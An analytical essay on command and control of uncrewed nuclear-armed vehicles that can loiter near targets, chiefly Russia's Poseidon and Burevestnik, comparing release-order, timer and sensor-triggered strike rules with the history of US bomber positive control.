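# Command and control of autonomous nuclear-armed systems that can wait near their targets

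## Nuclear command and what changes when the weapon can wait

A loitering nuclear system is an uncrewed nuclear-armed vehicle that can wait, moving or still, between its launch and its strike. The main examples are Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater vehicle, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. With these systems, commanders face a question that mostly doesn't arise with older weapons, which is who can still stop an uncrewed nuclear weapon after it has left its base and before it strikes. The answer depends on whether a message can reach the vehicle, and on how its builders programmed it to respond if a message arrives or if none does.

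Governments direct their nuclear forces through a system of people, procedures, sensors and links that connect leaders to weapons. The American military calls this nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The United States has published a good deal about its system and Russia far less, so this section has to use the American one as its model. Any application of it to a Russian weapon is inference.

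### From warning to execution

The chain begins with warning. Satellites detect the heat of a missile within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track its path (Cortino and Murphy, *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, 2026). The American system draws on both kinds of sensor before it sends an assessment to the President, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Because the two work on different physical principles, one faulty instrument is less likely to set off an alarm.

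The President then joins an emergency call with the Secretary of Defense and the country's most senior officers, who describe the attack and set out his options. He alone decides. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces this "sole authority" to a National Security Council paper of 1948. The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* notes that neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, though officers who doubted its legality would probably press for changes to it before refusing it.

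A missile launched from Russian territory takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast might take half that. Some analysts estimate that a President who wants to retaliate before the attack lands would have less than ten minutes to decide. This is the extreme case, and Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, points out that in other scenarios leaders could deliberate for days or weeks.

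The third step is authentication, the proof that an order is genuine. The President identifies himself to officers at the Pentagon with codes from a card that he reportedly carries at all times. The fourth step is transmission. US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces, sends emergency action messages over land lines, satellites and relay aircraft to missile silos, bombers and submarines. The fifth step is execution, in which the crews who receive the message check it themselves before firing.

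American doctrine defines nuclear command more broadly than this sequence suggests. It lists five functions, one of which, "force direction", covers the termination, destruction and disablement of nuclear weapons as well as their execution, in Shanahan's summary. Under this doctrine, commanders are supposed to be able to stop a nuclear attack as well as start one, but how far they can do so in practice depends on the weapon.

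### Always and never

Every link in the chain has to meet the always/never requirement. Nuclear weapons must always work when the President orders their use, whatever the conditions, and must never launch or detonate by accident or without his authority. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's judgement that satisfying both halves is effectively "impossible".

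Russia took its missiles off their targets after the Cold War, but according to reports that Horowitz and colleagues cite, a missile launched without a flight plan automatically reverts to its wartime target in the United States. This helps with "always", because automation would let Russian leaders retarget and fire the whole force in about ten seconds if they decided to launch. The same default hurts "never", because nothing on board can distinguish a hurried order from an error, so a missile launched by mistake would also fly to an American target and could start a nuclear war.

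Human commanders present the same trade-off. A local commander who already has authority to fire can retaliate after losing contact with the capital, but he can also fire when none of his superiors want him to. Giles David Arceneaux, in an essay for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, argues that states put stability at risk when they give commanders this ability early in a crisis.

Waiting makes it harder to ensure both that a nuclear weapon always works when properly ordered and that it is never used otherwise. Once a ballistic missile is in flight on a proper order, the "never" requirement hardly applies, since the leaders have already chosen the strike. A loitering vehicle can be under way without anyone having decided to strike, so both requirements apply in full, possibly for a long time, while no one can physically reach it. Adding a way to recall it would help with "never" but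 somewhat weaken "always", because a false or mistaken recall could disarm a weapon that its owner was counting on.

### Where the people sit

In established nuclear forces, people stay close to the weapon for as long as it waits. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish the launch platform from the delivery vehicle. The launch platform is the submarine, aircraft or launch site that the weapon leaves from. The delivery vehicle is the missile, bomb or torpedo that carries the warhead to the target, and it is not designed to return.

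The Minuteman III, the American land-based missile, sits in a silo for years while crews stand by in launch control centres. An E-6B aircraft can also serve as an airborne launch control post. All human judgement comes before launch. After that, the missile follows its trajectory to its assigned target automatically, as missiles of this type have done for decades, and nobody can call it back.

A missile submarine carries its weapons to sea with a crew aboard. The crew listens for an order, which the E-6B can also relay to submarines, and launches only after checking that the order is genuine. Because the submarine might survive an attack on the United States, the President can delay his response. The Congressional Research Service gives this as one reason why a massive launch in under 30 minutes was never his only option. A submarine on patrol is in this sense already a nuclear force that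 waits out of sight, but its missiles wait on board with the crew, and launching one is as irreversible as launching a missile from a silo.

The bomber is the closest existing equivalent to the new systems, because sending it out does not commit anyone to an attack. Bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis, before anyone has ordered an attack, and commanders can turn the crew back. The crew can also report what it sees and ask commanders to repeat an order. The crew's endurance largely limits how long a bomber can wait. Horowitz and colleagues put the longest B-2 missions at 40 hours. Here too, the decision can't be reversed once the crew releases a bomb or a cruise missile.

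The three systems differ in whether the last human check happens at the launch centre, in the submarine or in the aircraft, but in each of them somebody is near the weapon until it can no longer return. With a loitering nuclear system, the last person leaves the weapon before that point, and it goes on waiting with nobody nearby.

A weapon that can wait near its target changes the steps of the chain. Leaders may order the launch before any warning of an attack and withhold the release order, the authenticated instruction to carry out the strike. That order then has to reach a machine that is far from base and perhaps hidden. Software has to check the message, which a submarine's crew does now, and there is no crew on board to carry out the order or hesitate over it.

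### Three kinds of waiting

"Waiting" can mean quite different things, and the difference matters for what it would take to call off a strike.

A recoverable uncrewed platform, such as a nuclear-armed drone aircraft, could patrol like a crewed bomber. It could fly out, circle, come home and go out again, so recalling it would be routine. It could also stay on patrol longer than a human crew could. Uncrewed aircraft had already made 80-hour flights when Horowitz and colleagues wrote, and they thought refuelling could keep one up for several days. They describe a nuclear-armed version as a possibility and name none in service. A Russian air force general suggested in 2012 that Russia could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s. American officers have sounded much less keen. General Robin Rand, who then headed the command responsible for American bombers, said in 2016 that he expected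 the new B-21 to carry a crew and that he liked "the man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions.

A one-way vehicle that loiters after launch is a delivery vehicle like a missile, but it can wait like a bomber. Horowitz and colleagues observe in a note that if such a vehicle can loiter before it receives permission to strike, its launch need not mean that an attack is imminent. Launching it and striking with it require separate orders, whereas a missile needs only one. A government could launch the vehicle as a precaution, much as it might scramble bombers, and a foreign government that detected the launch would have trouble knowing whether the order to strike had also been given.

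Unlike a bomber, which can land when a crisis ends, a one-way vehicle has no planned return. Leaders who decide against the strike still have a live warhead to deal with, and with Poseidon or Burevestnik a reactor too. They then have to recover the vehicle, disable it or leave it deployed. Public sources do not establish which of these Russia could do. If recovery is difficult, deciding not to strike creates a problem that it would not create with a bomber, which seems undesirable in a nuclear weapon.

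A long journey has some of the same effects as loitering, even though the vehicle may already have its release order and be heading straight for its target rather than waiting. Horowitz and colleagues estimate that Poseidon, at its reported top speed, would take more than a day and a half to get from the Denmark Strait to New York. Its owners would have many hours in which they might want to change their minds, while the owner of a ballistic missile has about 30 minutes and no way to act on a change of mind.

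The third kind is a weapon lying dormant on the seabed, for which there is little evidence. Horowitz and colleagues, relying on the naval analyst H. I. Sutton, mention that Russia has reportedly developed a seabed launcher for Poseidon, which they call by its earlier name, Status-6. That 2019 report concerns a piece of equipment and does not show that Russia has put armed weapons on the seabed. If it did, the arrangement would resemble a missile silo without guards, maintenance staff or a launch crew nearby. Lying still takes little energy, so this wait could in principle be the longest of the three. The critical moment for control would be when the ship sets the weapon down and leaves, even though the weapon has not begun its journey and may never do so.

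There are also two periods when leaders might stop a dormant weapon. While it waits, they may only have to withhold the order to strike, provided that the weapon needs one. After they send the order and the weapon leaves the seabed for its target, they would have to get a second message to a moving vehicle under water.

### Steering and deciding

Writers often use "autonomous" to describe these weapons without distinguishing between automated movement and an automated decision to strike, which engineers can supply separately. Automated movement includes holding a course, avoiding obstacles and perhaps dodging pursuers. Every long-range ballistic missile navigates without help after launch, but that does not mean the missile made the decision to strike.

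The little public information about Poseidon mostly concerns how it moves. A 2016 Russian press article suggested that the vehicle might use artificial intelligence to evade anti-submarine forces. Sutton disagreed, expecting simple, reliable programming and a fairly direct route. Horowitz and colleagues, who report both views, found no evidence that Poseidon could select its own target. Their paper dates from December 2019, and a lack of evidence counts for less than usual when a programme is secret. Still, even the press article's more ambitious account concerns only how the vehicle reaches its destination. Such a vehicle could cross an ocean unaided and then do nothing until a person sent the release order.

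Choosing a target is separate from authorizing a strike. A vehicle might need a human order before it could strike, but then choose for itself which port or ship to hit. People would then have decided to launch a nuclear attack without fully deciding whom to attack. Horowitz and colleagues warn that such a weapon could widen a war by hitting the wrong target, conceivably one in a third country.

Existing political commitments are about the decision to strike. In its 2022 policy review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the President's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use, and Strategic Command repeated this in 2025 (Mishra and Reiner, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*). In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.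 Russia, whose weapons raise the problem, is not a party to either commitment. On a plain reading, neither text forbids a nuclear-armed vehicle that steers itself for weeks, so long as a person gives the order. The American wording is more demanding because it includes "terminate". A leader can start a strike with one message that gets through, but needs a link that still works afterwards to end it.

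Horowitz and colleagues take a harder line on uncrewed platforms, arguing that leaders who send one on patrol have effectively delegated the decision to start a nuclear war to some mixture of its communication links and onboard automation. That seems too strong for a vehicle that cannot strike without a fresh, authenticated order, because the software only has to recognise a decision that a person has made. The claim looks right for a vehicle whose instructions allow it to strike under other conditions, such as after a long silence. The two cases differ in what has to arrive from outside before the weapon will go off, not in whether the vehicle steers itself.

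Their worry remains even with the stricter design. A submarine crew that received an order it could not understand might hold back and ask for it again. The software on an uncrewed vehicle would accept or reject the message according to rules its builders wrote, perhaps years earlier, for the situations they had thought of.

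## The systems that exist, are being tested or have been proposed

Russia has tested two vehicles, Poseidon and Burevestnik, that might be able to wait near their targets, but by late October 2026 it had not announced that either was on combat duty. President Putin said on 12 May 2026 that work on both was "in the final stage", according to TASS's *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces*. The other candidates, which are further off, are bombers that might one day fly without a crew and large underwater drones that nobody has shown to carry nuclear weapons.

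Nearly every performance figure for the two Russian weapons comes from Russian officials, the Russian press, or outside analysts working from videos, photographs and physics. Independent confirmation is rare, and it mostly shows that a submarine sailed or a missile flew, not how far or how fast.

### Poseidon

Poseidon is shaped like a torpedo and runs on a small nuclear reactor. It is far larger than the standard heavyweight torpedo, which is 53 centimetres wide. Russian media describe Poseidon as about 20 metres long, 1.8 metres across and weighing 110 tonnes, according to the Bulgarian news report *Русия започна изпитанията на "Хабаровск* (Dnes.bg). *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) gives a length of 24 metres. Neither source offers a measurement to support its figure.

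Poseidon's speed matters more for control than its size, because it helps determine how long leaders have to change their minds after launch. The Russian newspaper Izvestia gave 60 to 70 knots (110 to 130 km/h), according to a Chinese summary in 凤凰网's *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026). Other accounts go up to 100 knots, which Dnes.bg says has not been independently confirmed. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton also uses 70 knots in *Killing KANYON* (undated), whose title uses NATO's name for the weapon, and he notes that this is already near the limit for ordinary torpedo-like objects. Seventy knots is therefore the safer figure to use, though it is reported rather than measured. Analysts put the range at about 10,000 kilometres, and the maximum depth is reportedly 1,000 metres, but nobody outside Russia has publicly confirmed either figure.

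The most important test took place on 28 October 2025, according to Putin. He said that Russia had used a booster engine to launch Poseidon from a submarine and had then started its reactor, which ran "for a certain period of time". He gave no distance, speed or duration, so his claim is narrower than the headlines suggested. He called this a first, which implies that no earlier submarine launch had got as far as running the reactor, although Russia had been developing and testing the weapon for about a decade. Dnes.bg reports that some Western observers noticed six unidentified ships in the Kara Sea that day, but this falls well short of confirming what happened under water.

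Two submarines can carry Poseidon. Russian shipbuilders converted the first, Belgorod, from an unfinished cruise-missile submarine and delivered it to the navy in July 2022. It has four launch tubes for Poseidon and has taken the weapon into Arctic waters for tests. The military analyst Dmitry Kornev told Izvestia that Belgorod is probably being used for the current test programme too.

The second, Khabarovsk, is the first submarine Russia designed for Poseidon from the start, and it reportedly has six tubes. The Sevmash shipyard began building it in 2014, missed a planned delivery date of 2020 and launched it on 1 November 2025. It first put to sea on 17 August 2026, according to several Russian military blogs. Nilsen found no announcement from the shipyard or Russian state media, but a photograph from social media shows the submarine leaving port, so the voyage itself is not in much doubt.

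It is less clear when Khabarovsk will enter service. Experts consulted by Izvestia expected delivery within one or two years. At the end of October 2026, Vladimir Maltsev, who heads a civic organisation that supports the navy, said the submarine would join the fleet soon. His statement was reported in *俄社会组织：“波塞冬”潜航器载具“哈巴罗夫斯克”号核潜艇即将列装海军部队* (2026), by the Chinese service of the Russian state agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社). The navy's commander, Admiral Alexander Moiseyev, had already said in July that the fleet included a Poseidon carrier, as Gazeta.ru reported in *Носитель ядерного «Посейдона» вошел в состав ВМФ России* (2026). He didn't name it, but he presumably meant Belgorod, since Khabarovsk had not yet sailed.

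A carrier can enter service before its weapon does. In the same month as Moiseyev's remark, Putin said Russia was still working to complete Poseidon and put it on combat duty.

Sevmash began building another carrier, Khabarovsk's sister submarine Orenburg, in 2025. Russia plans a third submarine in the class, but Nilsen could not establish whether its construction has started. Khabarovsk is to join the Pacific Fleet, for which Russia is building a dedicated base on the Kamchatka peninsula.

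All of these submarines have crews, so the problem of stopping an uncrewed weapon arises only after one of them launches a Poseidon. What happens after that depends on whether the weapon heads straight for a target.

### The claim that Poseidon can wait motionless

The boldest claim about a weapon's ability to wait appeared in Izvestia on 29 October 2026. The military analyst Dmitry Boltenkov told the paper that Poseidon could stay motionless on combat duty somewhere in the ocean, then "come to life" and begin its mission when it received a signal, according to Lenta.ru's *Российский ядерный «Посейдон» подежурит где-то в океане* (2026). If he is right, Poseidon fully qualifies as a loitering nuclear system.

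The evidence for this is thin. Boltenkov was speaking as an outside expert, not for the navy, and he cites no test or document in the remarks Lenta.ru quotes. He also speaks less cautiously than a technical assessment would, saying that Poseidon could instantly send the most developed countries back to the Stone Age.

The phrase "combat duty in the ocean" is also ambiguous. Experts in the same Izvestia article predicted that the first Poseidons would go on duty before 2030, and argued that Russia would need at least one carrier submarine at sea at all times. They seem to be describing ordinary submarine patrols, with the weapons in their tubes and a crew aboard. Such patrols could happen even if Boltenkov's much stronger claim is wrong, so the prediction doesn't support his claim.

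Sutton expects Poseidon to be simply programmed, for reliability, and to take a fairly direct route, depending on speed and depth to survive. He doubts that stealth was a motive for building it, and does not see it as a quiet vehicle that could enter a port undetected. But Boltenkov believes that an enemy could find a slow or motionless Poseidon only by chance.

These two views conflict less than they seem to. Sutton mainly describes how the weapon would travel to its target, while Boltenkov describes a wait before it sets off. A vehicle could lie still for a month and then take a fast, simple route. Sutton's argument therefore counts strongly against a Poseidon that travels the ocean making complex decisions, but only weakly against one that stays in place and listens before it sets off.

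But his point about reliability still applies, because a long wait is harder on the machinery than an immediate attack. The reactor would have to start, or keep running, after weeks or months without maintenance, and the vehicle would have to pick up a signal while submerged, which is itself a serious problem. In his account of the October 2025 test, Putin mentioned a reactor starting after a submarine launch, but no waiting period or signal. For now, it seems safest to treat motionless duty as a capability that Russia might want from Poseidon but has not publicly demonstrated.

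There is even less public evidence about the seabed launcher. Sutton mentions a seabed-launched variant called "Skif" in a parenthesis, and adds that a 1972 treaty on seabed weapons limits where Russia could place it. This is consistent with the 2019 report of a launcher that Horowitz and colleagues relied on, but they took that report from Sutton, so it is not independent confirmation. It is not publicly known how many launchers exist, whether Russia has tested one with a Poseidon inside, or whether any has gone to sea armed. Boltenkov's quoted remarks do not answer these questions, because they concern a motionless vehicle and do not mention a launcher.

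### Burevestnik

Burevestnik, which NATO calls Skyfall, is a cruise missile with a nuclear reactor in place of most or all of its fuel. General Valery Gerasimov, chief of Russia's general staff, reported to Putin that a missile had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours on 21 October 2025, and that this was not its limit. Both figures are official claims, and they imply an average speed of about 930 km/h.

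Norwegian officials have confirmed part of this. They said that a test took place on the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya in that period and that the missile flew "significantly longer than before", but they gave no distance or duration. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile*, by Hecla and Kemp (2026) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the source for this account and the most detailed public analysis of the weapon.

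They also estimated, by tracking disturbances in the booster exhaust in Russian video, that a prototype was flying at about Mach 0.79. Near sea level that is between 920 and 970 km/h, depending on air temperature, so Gerasimov's distance and flight time are consistent with the missile's apparent speed. This does not prove the distance, because anyone inventing one for a 15-hour flight would presumably have started from the right speed.

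Russia's nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile had a poor test record before 2025. Hecla and Kemp cite reports of more than a dozen failed launches before 2020, though US intelligence counted at least two of them as partial successes. An accident in 2019 killed at least five specialists. Russia claimed successful flights under nuclear power in October 2023 but released no technical details.

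After the 2025 flight, Putin told Gerasimov that Russia needed to "determine the possible uses" of the missile and begin preparing the infrastructure to deploy it, according to Castanet's *Russia has tested a new nuclear-capable missile, Putin and top general say*. The remark is striking because he had unveiled the weapon more than seven years earlier. It might have been a formality, but if the military had not decided what the missile was for, it had probably not decided who would control it in flight or under what orders.

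Russia may test its Burevestnik cruise missile again. In late August 2026, both of Russia's Il-976 aircraft, which track missiles and record their flight data, were at an airfield on Novaya Zemlya. The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) cites an analyst who told a Russian outlet that this could mean another launch was coming. The aircraft's presence is evidence of preparation but does not show that a launch followed.

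### How long Burevestnik could stay in the air

British intelligence credits Burevestnik with global range and an almost indefinite flight time, according to Euronews' *Rússia testa novo míssil nuclear. "Único no mundo", realça Putin* (2025). Whether that is realistic depends on the engine, which Russia has never publicly described. Hecla and Kemp tried to infer the engine's characteristics from external evidence.

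They started with Russian videos of the factory where the missiles stood. Using objects of known size in the videos for scale, including a workbench, a fire extinguisher and a pallet truck, they measured the missile at about 9.5 metres long with a wingspan of 5.6 metres. A comparison with 13 similar missiles suggested a mass of roughly 3,300 kilograms, give or take 800. They calculated the drag from the shape and mass, then used it to work out the thrust the engine needs in level flight, about 3.45 kilonewtons. In their engine model, each kilonewton of thrust takes around 1.25 megawatts of reactor heat, so the reactor would have to produce about 4.3 megawatts.

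This let them rule out some engines, including the ramjet that many observers had assumed Burevestnik used. A ramjet relies on high forward speed to compress the incoming air. At the missile's subsonic speed it would need more than 50 megawatts, far too much for a reactor that has to fit inside a body about 85 centimetres wide. They think a turbojet is most likely, probably a "direct-cycle" one, in which a compressor pushes outside air straight through the hot reactor core and out of the back.

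Hecla and Kemp assumed that the videos show the missile faithfully and that a reactor supplies most of its power, so their model can show that nuclear flight is feasible in a missile of this size but cannot prove that the October 2025 flight was nuclear. Their better evidence on that point is the short-lived fission products that Russian monitors detected after the 2019 accident, which strongly suggest that a test missile carried a reactor by then. Jeffrey Lewis, a missile specialist at Middlebury College who did not take part in the study, accepts that nuclear flight is feasible but calls the weapon "kind of useless" in Michigan Public's *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous*.

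They expect Burevestnik to be able to fly for "tens to hundreds of hours", which would limit how long it could wait near a target. Before the reactor ran out of fuel, radiation would weaken the metal and ceramic parts of the engine and airframe, lubricants would break down or run out, and the electronics would degrade. They note that radiation damage could shorten the working life of the missile's command and control systems. The equipment that would have to receive a recall order may therefore be deteriorating for as long as the missile waits.

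A hundred hours at 930 km/h would still take the missile more than twice around the Earth. That is enough for a roundabout attack, or for circling for some days while leaders decide. But the missile could not circle anywhere near indefinitely, and Hecla and Kemp conclude that these limits would restrict tactics based on loitering. Michigan Public reported that the missile flew in loops over the Arctic for hours during the October 2025 test. If that is accurate, Russia has shown that Burevestnik can circle, but not that it can receive an order and act on it while circling.

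Burevestnik also can't wait inconspicuously, because it has to keep flying with its reactor running. In every design that Hecla and Kemp modelled, neutrons from the reactor produced at least 5 trillion becquerels of radioactivity in the surrounding air for each megawatt-hour of reactor heat. (One becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) At their estimated power, a 15-hour flight would produce more than 300 trillion becquerels, mostly from argon-41, which loses half its radioactivity in under two hours. Leaking reactor fuel and worn engine parts would add to that.

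William Alberque, a former director at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, argues that Burevestnik's radiation makes it easy to track and its low speed makes it easy to shoot down. He also thinks that damage inside the missile casts doubt on its supposedly unlimited range, according to TWZ's *Here Is How Russia’s Skyfall Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile Actually Works*. The modelling agrees with his point about range, but his claim about tracking seems overstated. Hecla and Kemp say only that existing monitoring networks might detect some of the radioactive gases. Detecting gas downwind some hours later would show that the missile had passed, but not its current position.

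Extremely little public information has been found on Burevestnik's basing, readiness or command arrangements. Informal remarks by people close to the Russian military suggest that it might change its own route in response to defences. Like the early press reports about Poseidon, these remarks cover how the weapon gets to its target but not who decides that it should strike.

The idea dates from the Cold War, when engineers on the American Project Pluto worked on a nuclear ramjet missile that would fly at treetop height at three and a half times the speed of sound and drop nuclear weapons on several targets, hours or days apart. They ran a reactor for it on the ground in 1964, but the missile never flew. Burevestnik is closer to a lesser-known American design, a nuclear-powered version of the subsonic Snark missile that was meant to stay airborne for up to 200 hours. Hecla and Kemp say both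 projects ended because Congress saw no clear military purpose in nuclear propulsion, while other accounts stress the danger. Part of the appeal at the time was that such a craft might loiter near its target until it was ordered to attack.

### How long an attack would take

Both weapons are slow compared with a ballistic missile, even if they never loiter. At one reported speed, 70 knots (about 130 km/h), Poseidon would need about 77 hours to cover its reported range of 10,000 kilometres.

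| Weapon and speed | Where the speed comes from | Time to cover 10,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| Poseidon, 60 knots | Izvestia's lower figure | 90 hours |
| Poseidon, 70 knots | Izvestia's upper figure, also Sutton's | 77 hours |
| Poseidon, 100 knots | Unconfirmed claim | 54 hours |
| Burevestnik, 930 km/h | Average from Gerasimov's claim | 11 hours |

Even in a direct attack, Poseidon would travel for more than two days at any of these speeds. The order to strike might be badly out of date by the time the warhead arrives, because a ceasefire could have ended the war, a government could have fallen, or the leaders who gave the order could have learned that they acted on a false warning.

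Travel times could vary widely in practice. A carrier submarine could release Poseidon closer to its target, and from 2,000 kilometres the journey at 70 knots would take about 15 hours. Poseidon would take far longer if it moved slowly to avoid detection. No source gives a quiet cruising speed, but at an illustrative 10 knots, 10,000 kilometres would take more than 22 days. Burevestnik could also take much longer than 11 hours if it flew a roundabout route, for instance by approaching the United States from the south after a launch in the Arctic.

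### Aircraft and drones that might follow

The American B-21 bomber is the most concrete candidate for an uncrewed nuclear platform that returns to base. The US Air Force has described it as able to accommodate flight with or without a crew, and it has been flying with pilots aboard since November 2023. The clearest public statement of preference for nuclear missions is still General Rand's from 2016, when he said he wanted a person on board. He has since retired, and his preference does not bind his successors. But designing the aircraft to allow uncrewed flight is very different from planning to send it out alone with nuclear weapons. Because the design allows it, a later government could probably switch to uncrewed nuclear missions without ordering a new bomber, so the policy on crews matters more here than the aircraft's specifications.

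Russia's uncrewed bomber is even further off. The 2012 forecast that it might appear in the 2040s is weak evidence about any current programme. Hecla and Kemp raise the possibility that Burevestnik's reactor could lead to nuclear-powered drones that stay up for weeks or months to carry radar or relay communications. These drones would not necessarily carry warheads, and without them they would not raise the problem of stopping a nuclear strike, whatever other hazards they posed.

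China displayed large uncrewed underwater vehicles at its military parade in Beijing in September 2025. Their size alone is poor evidence of a nuclear role like Poseidon's, since a navy might want a large hull for mines, torpedoes, sensors or bigger batteries. Hecla and Kemp report that Chinese researchers have published most of the recent work on uncrewed nuclear-powered aircraft, and that all the papers published between 2018 and 2026 were computer studies with no public reference to experiments. The proposed uses range from gathering intelligence to supersonic flight at high altitude. This work shows interest in long endurance, but it does not show that China is building a nuclear-armed vehicle that can wait near its target.

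## Who decides, and when: launch and the order to strike

A loitering vehicle can leave its base before anyone has ordered an attack, so the decision whether to strike has to come later, perhaps weeks later.

Horowitz and colleagues cite a speech by Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary at the US State Department, to support their point that such a launch need not signal an imminent attack. But Ford (2019), in *Stability Engagement With Nuclear "Third Parties"*, imagined a government putting a nuclear-powered cruise missile into an indefinite "holding pattern" to frighten an opponent into concessions, and he expected the opponent to respond unpredictably and perhaps escalate. The two claims are compatible, because an opponent may detect the launch but can't see that no order to strike has been given.

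Splitting the decision can also let someone more junior order the launch. The evidence is the State Department's declassified 1958 *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, in which the head of the US Air Force complained to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, about the lack of authority to launch the bombers on alert. He argued that nobody would want to launch missiles on an uncertain warning, because they "could not be turned back" if the alarm proved false, whereas bomber crews would go home unless they received a second order. He told the Joint Chiefs that he had already instructed the commander of Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, to launch the alert force automatically in a defence emergency.

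The same reasoning could apply to a loitering vehicle. If requiring a second order to strike makes the launch seem safe, a government might let a lower-ranking officer order the launch, and on weaker evidence. This is an inference from the American case, because nothing public shows who in Russia could send out a Poseidon or a Burevestnik.

### What sets off the strike

Once the vehicle is deployed and waiting, a later release order, a timer, or readings from its own sensors could trigger the strike. Public sources do not show which of these Russia has chosen for either weapon. Boltenkov claims that a motionless Poseidon would "come to life" on receiving a signal. If true, this would suggest a release order.

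An invented case illustrates the differences. During a crisis, a government sends a vehicle to wait 500 kilometres from an enemy port. On the sixth day the two sides agree to a ceasefire.

If the vehicle can strike only on a later release order, it leaves with a target and a means of checking codes, but without permission to attack. It then waits for a message. If leaders decide to attack, they send an authenticated order, and the vehicle sets off for the port only after checking it. The person who sends that order makes the final decision, using the intelligence available that day. At 70 knots, Poseidon would need about four hours to cover the remaining 500 kilometres, so the warhead would explode about four hours after the decision, plus the time the message took to arrive. In the invented case, the port survives because no order follows the ceasefire.

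The drawback is that a lost message means no strike, even if the leaders wanted one. A government that expects to lose its capital or transmitters early in a war has reason to dislike this design.

With a clock, the leaders launch the vehicle under instructions to strike on the tenth day unless it receives a recall order, an authenticated instruction to abandon the strike. They have already decided to attack, and afterwards they can only call it off. If they remain alive, informed and in contact, this may feel much like holding back a release order. But if the link fails, the vehicle carries out a decision made ten days earlier. After the ceasefire, the leaders have four days to get a recall through before the vehicle destroys a port in a country they are no longer fighting.

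A submarine crew could report that it had received a recall, but a hidden autonomous vehicle might be unable to reply without giving away its position, or unable to reply at all. Leaders could then announce in good faith that they had called off an attack that was still going to happen.

With a sensor rule, the builders write conditions in advance, such as a nuclear explosion nearby, and somebody activates the rule before or during the wait. The vehicle compares its readings with the conditions and strikes if they match. The people who wrote the conditions and the person who activated the rule make the last human decision. The readings may be only seconds old, newer than anything a leader sees, but the human judgement about what they mean could be weeks or years old. Sensors can register a flash or a shock wave but not a ceasefire, so the agreement on the sixth day makes no difference unless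 someone can send the vehicle a cancelling order.

Some writers want roughly this kind of automation at the national level. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system based on artificial intelligence to keep its deterrent credible. Supporters hope such a system would prevent an enemy from escaping retaliation by killing the people who would order it.

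A sensor rule might also make a threat more frightening. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked more than 100 British members of parliament to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. Some read that Russian commanders controlled the threatened attack, and others that it would follow automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO's intervention. The automated version made them nine percentage points more likely to support backing down. They did not on average find the automated threat more believable, so it's unclear why it had this effect. The survey also presented the automation as fact, whereas a real government would struggle to prove that it existed.

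| Release rule | Who makes the last decision to strike | Information behind the decision | What a missing message causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike only on a later release order | The person who sends the order during the wait | Current when sent, and about four hours old at detonation in the example | No strike, even if leaders ordered one |
| Strike at a preset time unless recalled | The person who orders the launch; afterwards leaders can only choose whether to recall | Ten days old in the example | The strike goes ahead, even if leaders tried to stop it |
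| Strike when sensors report stated conditions | The people who write the conditions and switch the rule on | Sensor readings seconds old, but human judgement from before or early in the wait | Nothing changes, unless the message was a cancelling order or the rule treats silence as a condition |

A real design could combine these rules. Leaders might send a release order that takes effect after a delay, or let sensors trigger a strike only during a period they had approved. Any combination that allows a strike without a fresh order has the weaknesses of the clock or the sensor rule for as long as that permission lasts.

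### The bombers that waited for a second order

The United States applied the release-order rule to crewed aircraft for years. The Air Force called the procedure "Fail Safe" and later "positive control". President Eisenhower approved it in 1958, according to the National Security Archive, a research organisation that publishes declassified documents.

When an alert came, the bombers took off and headed towards their targets. Before take-off, officers told the crews to turn back at a given point on the route unless they had received the "go" word. Time reported in *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, an article from the period, that crews never knew when they set out whether the alert was a test, and that they could not arm their weapons until they had passed the turn-back point.

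A radio failure would therefore have prevented an attack rather than caused one. In tests described in the Air Force memo, the "go" word reached 95% of the aircraft. In a war, the other 5% would have turned back without dropping their bombs. If the crews had instead had orders to attack unless recalled, the same failure rate would have left about 5% of the aircraft attacking after leaders had called off the strike. Better radios would reduce the number of failures under either rule, but only the rule determines whether a failure leads to a missed strike or an unwanted one.

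Strategic Air Command went on to keep armed bombers in the air around the clock, which is the closest precedent for a loitering nuclear weapon. In a trial called Head Start, B-52s flew continuously from a base in Maine between September and December 1958 (Burr, 2010). They flew over Canada and Greenland and refuelled in the air. Headquarters sent them frequent radio messages that needed no answer, and a different message would have committed them to combat. A second trial, in 1959, kept five B-52s airborne at all times, with each crew flying for 24 hours (Strategic Air Command, 1991). By 1961 the command had flown more than 6,000 such missions.

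Much of this procedure could work without a crew. Software can treat silence as an instruction not to attack, require a coded second order, and keep the warhead unarmed until the vehicle passes a set point. It might enforce these rules more strictly than crews did. Burr cites a former B-52 pilot, Don Clawson, who wrote that, contrary to what films had suggested, the aircraft had no electronic device to stop its crew from arming and dropping the bombs. The system relied on the crew's integrity. An uncrewed vehicle with a coded lock on its warhead would not have that weakness.

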